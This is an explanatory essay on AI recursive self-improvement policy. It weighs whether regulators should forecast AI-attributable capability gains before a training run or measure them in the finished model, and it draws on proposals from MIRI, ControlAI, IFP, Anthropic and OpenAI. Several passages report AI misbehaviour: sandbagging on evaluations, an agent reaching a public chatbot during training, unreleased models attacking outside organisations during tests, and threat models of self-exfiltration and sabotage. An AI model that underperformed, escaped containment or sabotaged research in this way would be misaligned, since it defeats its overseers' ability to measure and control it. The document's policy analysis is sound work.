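# Forecasting AI-assisted capability jumps before training versus detecting them afterward

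## What a capability gain threshold measures and when it can be applied

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build new ones by writing code, running experiments and proposing changes to how a new model learns. A capability gain threshold is one proposed limit on this practice. It allows AI to help with AI research, but requires a developer to stop or hold back a new model if that help makes it too much more capable than it would otherwise have been. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on its successor until people can no longer follow or correct the results.

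A regulator could apply the threshold before the developer trains the model, using forecasts, or afterward, using tests of the trained model. Forecasts and tests provide different information, so they lead to different mistakes.

### Why limit the gain and not the help

The simplest alternative is to ban AI systems from helping to improve AI. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the non-profit ControlAI for preventing AI that people cannot control, included "No AIs improving AIs" among its safety conditions. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, words the condition as a flat prohibition on AI systems improving or developing other AI systems, particularly those that people did not write directly.

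The plan barred AI from a "major role" in improving AI, but exempted trivial functions and an assistant's typo corrections. A language model that trains itself by optimising its own parameters would break the rule. Critics doubted that anyone could draw a workable line between these cases. Many programmers, for example, let an assistant draft a function and then edit it. They could have written the function themselves, only more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its role counts as major. The critics concluded that the condition would be either too costly for companies to accept or too loose to matter, and that it added little to the plan's other conditions.

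The plan's authors replied that their definition of "found systems" narrows the rule. It covers only AI systems that developers find by mathematical optimisation and exempts anything people write by hand, which they think cuts the cost a good deal. But one commenter pointed out that the weights of ChatGPT, and of nearly every other useful AI system, come from this kind of optimisation. The objection seems right, since coding assistants are found systems, and so are the models they help to build. The definition therefore spares people who write conventional software but does little for the AI developers whose costs the critics had in mind.

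A flat ban has since become harder to comply with. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A developer in that position could not obey a flat ban without overhauling how it works.

A gain threshold would let all of this continue as long as the resulting model stayed within the limit. The US think tank IFP argued for a similar approach in August 2026, a month after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP proposes thresholds for the automated research activities that carry severe risks. When an activity crosses one, companies would have incentives to move people and computing power toward safety research or toward spreading existing AI more widely. Progress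 under these thresholds might still be much faster than today's. IFP also sees thresholds as a possible compromise, because part of the dispute is over how large a speedup is possible, and someone who expects a small speedup gives up little by agreeing to stop at a large one.

The other alternative to a capability gain threshold is a limit on inputs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total computing power ("compute") that a company may spend on internal research. Such a cap can be applied without estimating what the AI contributed, but it restricts fruitless experiments as well as dangerous ones. Compute may also become a poorer guide to progress. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* observes that a lab can now easily rule out extremely rapid progress at a rival because it can see roughly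 how much compute the rival has. Very fast improvement in software would make that check less reliable.

### The gain as a difference between two models

Consider an invented case. An AI system proposes a change to a developer's training recipe, meaning the choices about data, model design and learning procedure that govern a training run. The developer wants to use the changed recipe in its next full run, the large run that produces the model in question, and a regulator has to decide whether that run may start. What the regulator needs to know is the AI-attributable gain:

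G = C(actual) − C(without AI help)

A gain threshold sets a limit on G, the difference between C(actual), the new model's capability, and C(without AI help), the capability it would have had if no AI had helped in its development. G differs from the improvement over the developer's previous model, since extra compute and human ideas would have produced some improvement anyway. Suppose the previous model scored 100 on some scale, and the new one scores 109 but would have scored 106 without AI help. The total improvement is 9 points, and G is 3.

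The scale for measuring capability gains has to come from tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in one domain. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. Anthropic recounts that models went from low single digits to near the ceiling on SWE-bench in two years, and a benchmark can't measure further gains once models reach its ceiling. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one score per model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government measure models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, and ideally include private benchmarks that developers would find harder to game. The choice of index can change the result. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos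 models on a steeper trend, while Epoch's showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

C(without AI help) is the harder term, partly because "without AI help" has more than one meaning. The regulator might hold compute fixed and ask what the old recipe would have produced on the same chips. Or it might hold the date fixed and ask what the developer would have had ready by then without AI. The second reading usually gives a larger gain because it also counts the time AI saved by writing code and running experiments. A human researcher might have found the same change a few months later, in which case the AI only made it available sooner.

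Diffuse AI help is very hard to subtract. Anthropic tried to do so in March 2026 by asking 130 research staff how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have pursued regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites research by the evaluation group METR showing that developers can overestimate such speedups. Even an accurate figure would describe output per person, which does not convert into index points. When Anthropic's staff began to merge more code, for example, human review became the new bottleneck.

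Better surveys would not identify the causal effect of better AI research ability on the productivity of later development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) says that evaluations in general do not yet identify this effect either, though they increasingly measure parts of the feedback loop. The paper places the danger at the point where gains in research ability reproduce themselves from one development cycle to the next faster than further progress gets harder. A limit on G for each model is only a rough guard against that. Ten successive models could each stay just under the limit and still add up to a very large gain, particularly if the regulator counts the AI help in each model as part of the ordinary baseline for the next.

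### From pilot run to release

Developers can leave out a recipe change that an AI invented, so they can test its effect in pilot runs, which are small training runs that use a tiny fraction of the full run's compute. The developer trains two sets of small models that differ only in the AI's change and compares their pretraining loss.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is its average prediction error. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. A consistent difference in loss between the two sets of pilot models is evidence of the change's effect, since nothing else was deliberately varied. With pilots at several sizes, the developer can fit a scaling law, a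 formula that relates model size, data or compute to a model's error or score, and use it to predict the result of the full run.

Before training, both terms of G are forecasts, though they rest on a like-for-like comparison. The forecasts also require converting loss to index points, because small models mostly fail the tasks that the index scores. Suppose the forecasts are 106 points for the old recipe and 109 for the changed one, and the limit on G is 5 points. The forecast gain is 3 points, so the regulator lets the run start. If the regulator had refused at this stage, the developer would have lost little beyond time and what it spent on the pilots.

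Pretraining the full model takes weeks or months. During that time, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test. A regulator could order a halt based on those tests, but the developer would already have spent part of the training budget.

Post-training comes next and shapes the model's skills and behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A regulator could reasonably require separate permission for this stage, because two developers can start from the same pretrained model and end up with models of quite different abilities, a difference that a forecast from pretraining loss does not cover. IFP says the effect of scaling up one major form of post-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, is poorly understood outside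 the companies.

Evaluators can measure C(actual) for the finished model only after post-training. Suppose the new model scores 113 instead of the expected 109. Subtracting the forecast of 106 for the old recipe gives a gain of 7 points, which is over the limit. If that gain is real, this is a missed crossing, meaning that the regulator permitted a run whose model exceeds the threshold. The opposite error is a false refusal, where the regulator stops a run whose model would have stayed under the threshold. But the scaling law's forecasts may have been 4 points too low for both recipes. In that case, the old recipe would have reached 110, the true gain is still 3 points, and the regulator was right to permit the run.

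The score of 113 fits both explanations equally well. The finished model's capability has now been measured, but C(without AI help) is still a forecast because the developer never did the training run needed to measure it. Before training, the regulator subtracted one forecast from the other, so any error they shared cancelled out. That error remains when a measurement replaces one of the forecasts. The developer could test this by training a second full-size model on the old recipe, at roughly the price of the first, but the comparison would isolate only the effect of the recipe change and not that of the diffuse help.

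The company then usually uses the finished model internally before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's charts of staff output mark internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's later release. This gap matters a great deal for a gain threshold because the new model can start work on its successor during internal use, so a regulator that waits for release may be measuring a model that has already contributed to the next one. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill of June 2026 that IFP describes, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. The bill does not address how much AI help went into making those models.

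Existing proposals place their decisions at several of these points. ControlAI would require a licence before any training run above 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), along with compute and application licences, so that oversight extends before, during and after development. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would have companies demonstrate that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it. AI Futures Project would restrict internal use, letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Plan A, a proposed US–China deal summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions from automated research and hold progress to a more historic pace.

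None of these is a limit on G. No published proposal appears both to set such a limit and to fix when a regulator should apply it; Anthropic's own threshold is a company commitment, not a general rule. IFP leaves the size and timing of its thresholds to later analysis. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* comes closest to setting out the choice of timing, although its test is whether a model meaningfully improves the automation of AI research. In one version, companies need permission before any training run above a compute threshold. In the other, they need no permission, but making a system that meaningfully improves that automation is illegal. Forethought judges prior permission more restrictive and after-the-fact illegality riskier.

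## The case for deciding before training

Punishing a developer for building a forbidden model may deter other developers, but it can't undo what the model did. AI Futures Project argues that existential risk has to be assessed in advance, because evaluation after the fact doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable. Aviation regulators can investigate a crash and change the rules for later flights, but people couldn't do the same if an AI system permanently took control away from them.

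Judging by the group's own numbers, a regulator would learn little by waiting. In its example, the group assumes three frontier companies and regulation that holds the overall chance of an irreversible AI takeover to around 40%, which it converts to an average of roughly 1% per company per month. At that rate, the three companies would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months, since 1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40. Yet the chance that nothing went wrong in any one of those months would be about 97%, so a clean record would be very weak evidence of safety.

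This argument supports judging risk in advance, but that can also be done after training. An assessor could forecast the risks of a finished model while the developer keeps it sealed off, then decide whether anyone may use it. The argument also concerns a model's overall capability, while a gain threshold limits only the gain attributable to AI help. A model could become dangerous through extra compute alone, with an AI-attributable gain near zero. The threshold therefore guards against irreversible failure only if large gains from AI help are a likely route to it.

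### Why a finished model may already be too late

The case for stopping before the model exists comes mainly from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It was written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In a 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that once a system exists that could cause catastrophic harm just by running, regulators have to control its use as well as the training of its successors. They say the same of an AI that can automate much of AI development, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for limits on hardware. Controls on use would also be more invasive than controls on training. According to the draft treaty's notes, verifying whether someone is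 creating a new AI is much easier than verifying whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

Deciding not to train a model prevents its developer from losing control of it, which can happen even if the model is never released. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers could steal a company's AI software and build on it without needing a skilled workforce. AI agents could also copy themselves onto the internet and keep improving there, or take compute meant for experiments and use it for unauthorised research.

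Some harm might happen before there is a finished model to measure. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), says that an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. This is much less serious than theft or takeover, but it shows that a model can act outside its intended limits during training.

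Refusing a run before it starts also saves its cost. By the estimate in the draft treaty's notes, a training run of 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP) takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. At the same rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 16,000 of those chips for a week. Around 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

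A developer that has not yet paid for a training run has less reason to resist a refusal, since it can put the chips to other uses, such as serving customers. After the run, it would have to shelve a model it had paid for, and it would have a strong motive to dispute the measurement. Rivals create pressure at either point, though. InfoCom reports that OpenAI publicly said its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt it competitively, and that it didn't know whether other labs applied comparable standards. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic put off pretraining new frontier models by six weeks. Companies can evidently delay before training, but a six-week delay is much easier to accept than a refusal.

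### What a regulator can decide

Suppose again that the limit on the gain attributable to the AI is 5 index points, and that a developer forecasts 106 points with its old recipe and 109 with the AI's change. The regulator has several options short of refusing the run, and each requires different evidence from the developer.

The regulator can approve the run outright only if it can check both forecasts. The developer would submit both recipes, a list of the changes that AI proposed, and the loss of every pilot run, including the ones that went badly. It would also submit the fitted scaling law with its margin of error, and the method for converting loss to index points. Such a review could be intrusive. Under the draft treaty, for example, the authority would receive all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and its staff would get supervised access to all the data. The authority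 would also approve some small modifications in advance, and the developer would report each one as it made it. A gain threshold would need a similar rule, because partway through the run an AI assistant might suggest a change that nobody has tested in a pilot.

The regulator could instead approve the run up to a ceiling on compute or capability. For a compute ceiling, the developer would state its planned total, including post-training, and let inspectors check how it uses the chips. A capability ceiling requires a list of tests, a schedule for running them on checkpoints, and a plan for what happens if the model reaches the ceiling early. AI Futures Project thinks companies might need explicit contingency plans for a training run that ends up more capable than expected. In the example, the capability ceiling would be 111 points, which is the forecast for the old recipe plus the permitted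 gain. Any error in that forecast would shift the ceiling by the same amount. If the old recipe would really have reached 110, the ceiling would stop a model with a true gain of barely more than 1 point.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed capability limits for AI models. As InfoCom describes the proposal, companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. The limits would be based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means it is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones.

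This measure suits a decision before training, because loss is what scaling laws predict best. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. And the proposal limits the level of capability, so the same limit would apply to two equally capable models even if AI had done most of the work on one and none on the other.

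If the forecasts are too uncertain for the regulator to decide, it could require larger pilot runs. Before running them, the developer would submit the planned sizes and state which results would count for or against permission. Suppose the full run is to use 10^26 FLOP and the largest pilots so far used 10^23, so the forecast has to extrapolate over a thousandfold increase in compute. Another pair of pilots at 10^24 FLOP, one for each recipe, would reduce that to a hundredfold and use 2% as much compute as the full run. That seems worthwhile if the result could change the decision, though it would also delay the developer.

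The regulator could also permit the run on condition that the developer removes a change. This requires pilot runs that leave out each AI-proposed change one at a time, because changes can interact and their separate effects may not add up. If the forecast gain was 7 points with two changes and 4 with one of them left out, the developer could go ahead with just the other. The developer can't remove help that isn't tied to a specific change, such as the hours an assistant saved on the data pipeline.

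Refusal is the obvious decision when the forecast gain is clearly over the limit and the developer won't remove enough changes. The decision is harder when the forecast is too vague to show whether the gain is over the limit, because it then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the draft treaty, a run can be denied solely because the developer didn't give staff enough access to the data. A similar rule for the gain threshold would deny a run unless the developer showed that the gain was under the limit. This would give developers a strong reason to run good pilots, but it would also stop some harmless runs whose developers could not show that they were harmless.

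In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now. A regulator that requires separate permission for post-training could still borrow from this proposal by asking, at the same point in development, for a new forecast of the capability gain based on the model that pretraining actually produced.

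### Compute caps

A regulator can also act before training without forecasting capability. The draft treaty would do this by limiting compute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, the latter mainly to stop people from substantially modifying existing models. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and wait for written approval from on-site US and Chinese inspectors. The treaty calls 10^22 FLOP the Monitored Threshold, but it works as a licensing threshold because either country's inspectors can withhold approval or require modifications. Runs below it need no permission. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also had two levels, a Moratorium Threshold that states agree not to exceed and a Danger Threshold that triggers regulation.

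The 10^24 FLOP limit is low enough to rule out models that companies have already trained. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. In the treaty's notes, they write, "We would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system," but they reject that approach because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. The difficulty of predicting training results therefore weakens the case for permitting runs based on forecast gains, but it is one of the main reasons for having a compute cap.

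Because a cap ignores the AI-attributable gain, it can get individual cases badly wrong. It would forbid a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a recipe that people devised without AI help, where the gain is zero. It would also allow a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on an AI-devised recipe with an efficiency multiplier of 10, meaning that the old recipe would need ten times the compute to match the result. The model would be about as good as one trained with the old recipe on 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

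Scher and colleagues accept that a compute cap alone misses gains from better algorithms. They cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over two years, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would match a 10^25 FLOP run using today's methods. Progress can also come in jumps. According to one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Scher and colleagues worry most about such jumps because there could be little warning.

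The treaty's drafters respond by proposing to restrict the research as well. The treaty would let its authority control or ban work on training methods that would significantly increase general capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute they require. Inspectors would check that runs above 10^22 FLOP use only techniques on an approved list, and a new method in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. The authority could also test models from permitted runs to see how much algorithms had improved anyway, and lower the thresholds in response. The drafters admit that a research ban is hard to verify, because a small project might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

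This defence of the treaty seems adequate if the research ban can be enforced. It offers little to someone who wants a gain threshold, because the ban forbids the research that a gain threshold is supposed to allow. The authority would also still have to estimate the size of a method's effect in advance, much as a regulator with a gain threshold would, to decide whether the method would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut compute.

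### The nine-month rule

AI Futures Project suggests that models used in AI research be at least about nine months old, a rule that would not limit the size of new models. To apply it, auditors would need to know when each model finished training and have enough access to judge whether its work counts as AI research. The group thinks auditors could learn to make that judgement with some practice. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, unless the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

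The rule becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, which is useful to anyone worried about runaway improvement. Suppose the best models improve by 12 points a year on some capability index. A nine-month-old assistant is then 9 points behind the frontier. If they improve by 48 points a year, it is 36 points behind. The regulator doesn't have to know how fast models are improving, and sceptics of rapid self-improvement would expect to give up little by accepting the rule, as with IFP's thresholds. The rule would also delay the point at which AI systems can sabotage research or train their successors to share their goals, and the public would probably get each model before the developer used it for AI research.

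But the rule doesn't limit how much an older model may contribute, so a very good idea from one could still produce a jump. The developer may adopt a recipe change proposed by an AI that finished training ten months ago, however large the gain, but may not use help from one that finished eight months ago, even if the gain is tiny.

The group also mentions a more complicated alternative, a cap on the index score of any model that assists AI research. The score would track the assistant's ability better than its age does, and it is measured on an existing model, so the cap needs no forecast either. The group says that one country acting alone could hold the cap constant over time only if the cap were fairly high. Like the nine-month rule, the cap would not limit the size of the new model's gain.

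### What EU law requires before a run

The European Union already requires developers to notify the regulator of some training runs in advance. *Article 52* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, applies to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of it becoming known that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets it if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, ten times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training.

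Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), because developers allocate compute well ahead of training, they should estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts and notify the Commission if it will pass the threshold. The notification has to give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer should keep tracking its compute in case the total passes the threshold later. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

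Capability forecasts play a small part in this procedure. A developer can argue that its model will not have high-impact capabilities despite its training compute, and the European Commission says the argument should include actual or expected benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses. The burden of proof is on the developer. A developer trying to build the best model in the world has no use for this argument, so the Commission may get no forecast for the runs that matter most to a gain threshold. The notification also doesn't cover how much AI helped with the training recipe.

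Article 52 doesn't permit the Commission to refuse a run, and it doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer, so the developer can notify the Commission and start training on the same day. If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the model counts as having systemic risk, and the developer has to assess and reduce those risks from the start of the large pretraining run onward. The procedure is closer to the advance notice of major training runs that MIRI suggests the US and China give each other as an early step before they agree on binding limits.

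## The case for measuring the finished model

A regulator that refuses a run before it starts will never find out whether the refusal was a mistake. Suppose again that the limit on the AI-attributable gain is 5 index points, and that the pilot runs point to a gain of 6. If the true gain would have been 3, the regulator has blocked a useful model, and the developer can't prove it without training the model. If the regulator mistakenly allows a run, people can still test the finished model.

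The best reason to wait until after training is probably that the regulator can then base a refusal on what the model did in testing, and the developer can contest the result by having someone else repeat the tests. Evaluators can also measure how wrong the forecast for each finished model was, which should improve later forecasts.

Waiting looks even better if AI help matters less than people fear. IFP thinks that even full automation of AI research might only keep capability growing at its present rate, for example because data runs short or because gains in mathematics don't carry over to messier work. If so, a regulator that refused every training run with an uncertain forecast would block many harmless models that it would have allowed after measuring them, since most of their gains would be under the limit.

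Direct tests can also be wrong. A model may perform below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model a little further on AI research tasks, and by having AI auditors search the developer's work for signs that the developer trained the model to underperform. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, evaluators who can't overcome sandbagging should assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. A refusal under a gain threshold also still rests partly on extrapolation, because the capability without AI help remains a forecast.

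### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

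- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall capability, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend, if it continued, would probably accelerate further.

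Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold effective scale-up, so a year at double the rate would bring about an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, AI help would have to raise algorithmic efficiency 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one (3³ = 27). Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

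A developer could also double its pace by buying far more chips or hiring far more people, but Anthropic doesn't count those speedups. Growth from spending slows when the money or electricity runs out, whereas growth from AI research can lead to more growth. Anthropic has other thresholds for models that are dangerous whatever the cause, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons.

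Anthropic's threshold requires only that the attribution be plausible, which helps because the cause of a finished model's gain is hard to establish. If the company had to prove the cause, it might never meet the threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in November 2026 that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

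Unlike a limit on G, this threshold concerns the pace across several models. It could catch a series of models that each stayed just under a per-model limit, but it doesn't cap the gain of any one model. Anthropic has also changed the definition. In March 2025, it had separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for dramatic acceleration. The present wording comes from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still treated that version as the latest in November.

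Because the threshold includes the words "or expect", Anthropic can meet it before measuring a doubling. The company has the best data on its own models, but it chose not to wait for that measurement. In November 2026, it told investors that it had met the threshold, as Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the same filing, it admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after the fact.

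Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, more testing of how its models behave, and risk reports with outside review. It commits to delaying development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

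### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's threshold is further off and has a stricter consequence. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, which calls for tighter security, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator of this is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

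At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met the Critical standard. Anthropic would act at a doubling, but mostly by adding safeguards while development continued.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the lagging indicator would trigger too late. If "several months" means six, a developer working at five times the old pace would make two and a half years of progress before it had to stop (the post puts this at roughly three). OpenAI also doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to tell whether two are equivalent. The post argues that a sustained fivefold speed-up might fall within measurement error. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that better pretraining algorithms halve the compute a model needs every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval). That is a threefold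 range on what the post considers the best-measured trend.

This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a twofold threshold than for a fivefold one. Suppose evaluators measured the pace before and after AI began to help, each time with the same relative precision as Epoch's estimate and with independent errors. The ratio of the two rates would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. The 95% interval for a measured fivefold speed-up would then run from about 2.2 to 11, which rules out no speed-up. For a measured doubling, it would run from 0.9 to 4.5, so there might have been no speed-up. A few months of data would probably give an even less precise rate.

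A capability index may do better. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate is precise enough to show an acceleration, but not whether the rate more than doubled.

The post also criticizes OpenAI for certifying itself. In the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk category with no outside evaluators. The post proposes that an independent body order a halt once models can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a skilled person two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading machine learning conference. Outsiders could check this threshold more easily than a fivefold speed-up. But like the perplexity limits that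 OpenAI's leaders proposed, it caps the level of ability rather than the gain from AI help.

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its judgement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who saw a private version of the report, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its threshold. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Others therefore can't easily check METR's conclusions.

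### What a regulator can still decide

Suppose the finished model scores 113, and the regulator concludes that the true gain is 7 points, 2 over the limit. The regulator could still restrict the model's release by barring its sale or allowing only selected customers to use it. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But on its own, restricting release does little about self-improvement, because the developer can keep using the model internally. It also widens the gap between the company's models and the public's, which IFP thinks could concentrate economic and political power.

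A ban on using the model for AI research addresses self-improvement directly, and the developer could still sell the model. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has adopted a mild version, a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help research future ones. At 12 points of improvement a year, 14 days amounts to about half a point, compared with 9 points for the nine-month rule.

The regulator could also make the developer retrain the model without the AI's change. This is fairly cheap if the change was to post-training, since the developer can restart from the pretrained model. If the change was to pretraining, the developer has to pay for most of the run again. Training the finished model to do worse would cost less, but evaluators would then have to work out whether it had lost the ability or just stopped showing it.

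A stricter order would have the developer lock away the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run. The developer could still use the model later with better safeguards, but someone could steal the weights in the meantime. Deleting the weights removes that risk, but the developer would still have the training recipe and what its staff learned, so it could train an equivalent model for the price of another run. If the model had already written training data or proposed research ideas, those would also remain unless the order covered them.

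Lastly, the regulator could leave the model alone and restrict its successor, perhaps by postponing the next run or subtracting the 2 excess points from the next model's limit.

### Adjusting compute to measured capability

The AI Futures Project proposes restricting later models by limiting the compute companies can use to make them more capable. Each company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on serving outside customers, for example 70%, and another minimum on safety research that it publishes, perhaps 25%. These figures would leave 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares. The government would measure frontier models, including internal ones, and adjust the minimums based on the results.

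A company with 100,000 chips would then have 5,000 for capability research. If the government found that models were improving too fast, it might raise the customer share to 73%, which would leave 2,000. Raising the share to 100% would amount to a pause.

The group requires publication because auditors would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research. A company that spent its safety share on better models would have to give the results to its competitors. Even so, the group assumes in its projections that safety research advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, because otherwise they could get around the limit through outside customers.

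The scheme avoids the hardest part of a gain threshold because the government only has to know how fast capability is growing, not why. It also allows small corrections, whereas a threshold would force the government to either permit or refuse. But each correction comes after the model that prompted it, and the delay matters more as progress speeds up. The group itself thinks well-run risk assessments would work better than a constant compute share, which adds most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when a slowdown is least useful. Tightening the shares as capability rises could partly fix this if the government measured and acted quickly enough.

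### Deletion orders

US law has a precedent for making a company destroy a finished model. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data it had obtained deceptively from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from the data. In 2021, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The diet company WW accepted a similar order in 2022 over data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

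These orders cover the trained model as well as the data, but they depend on unlawful conduct toward consumers. The FTC came closest to treating a system as dangerous in itself in its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It alleged that the chain's facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. But the FTC was responding to harm that people had already suffered, and the system was far simpler than a frontier language model. Most of these orders were also settlements, so courts have rarely had to decide how far the FTC's power extends.

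None of them required deletion because a model was too capable. A regulator would probably need a new statute or a licence condition to order deletion for an excessive capability gain. The law on deception is a more limited and untested route. If a company publicly promised to halt at a threshold and then secretly carried on, the FTC might treat the promise as misleading. But it could enforce only the threshold the company had chosen.

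### Two late halts in 2026

IFP recounts that unreleased OpenAI models attacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face, during OpenAI's tests in July 2026. OpenAI was not applying a gain threshold, and the incident doesn't show how much AI had helped to build the models. It does show that a decision at release can come too late, because testing itself can lead to harm. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI strengthening its monitoring and containment at all stages of training. A regulator that relies on measuring finished models would have to require secure testing first. A forecast of the gain might not have prevented the attack either, since the gain may have been small.

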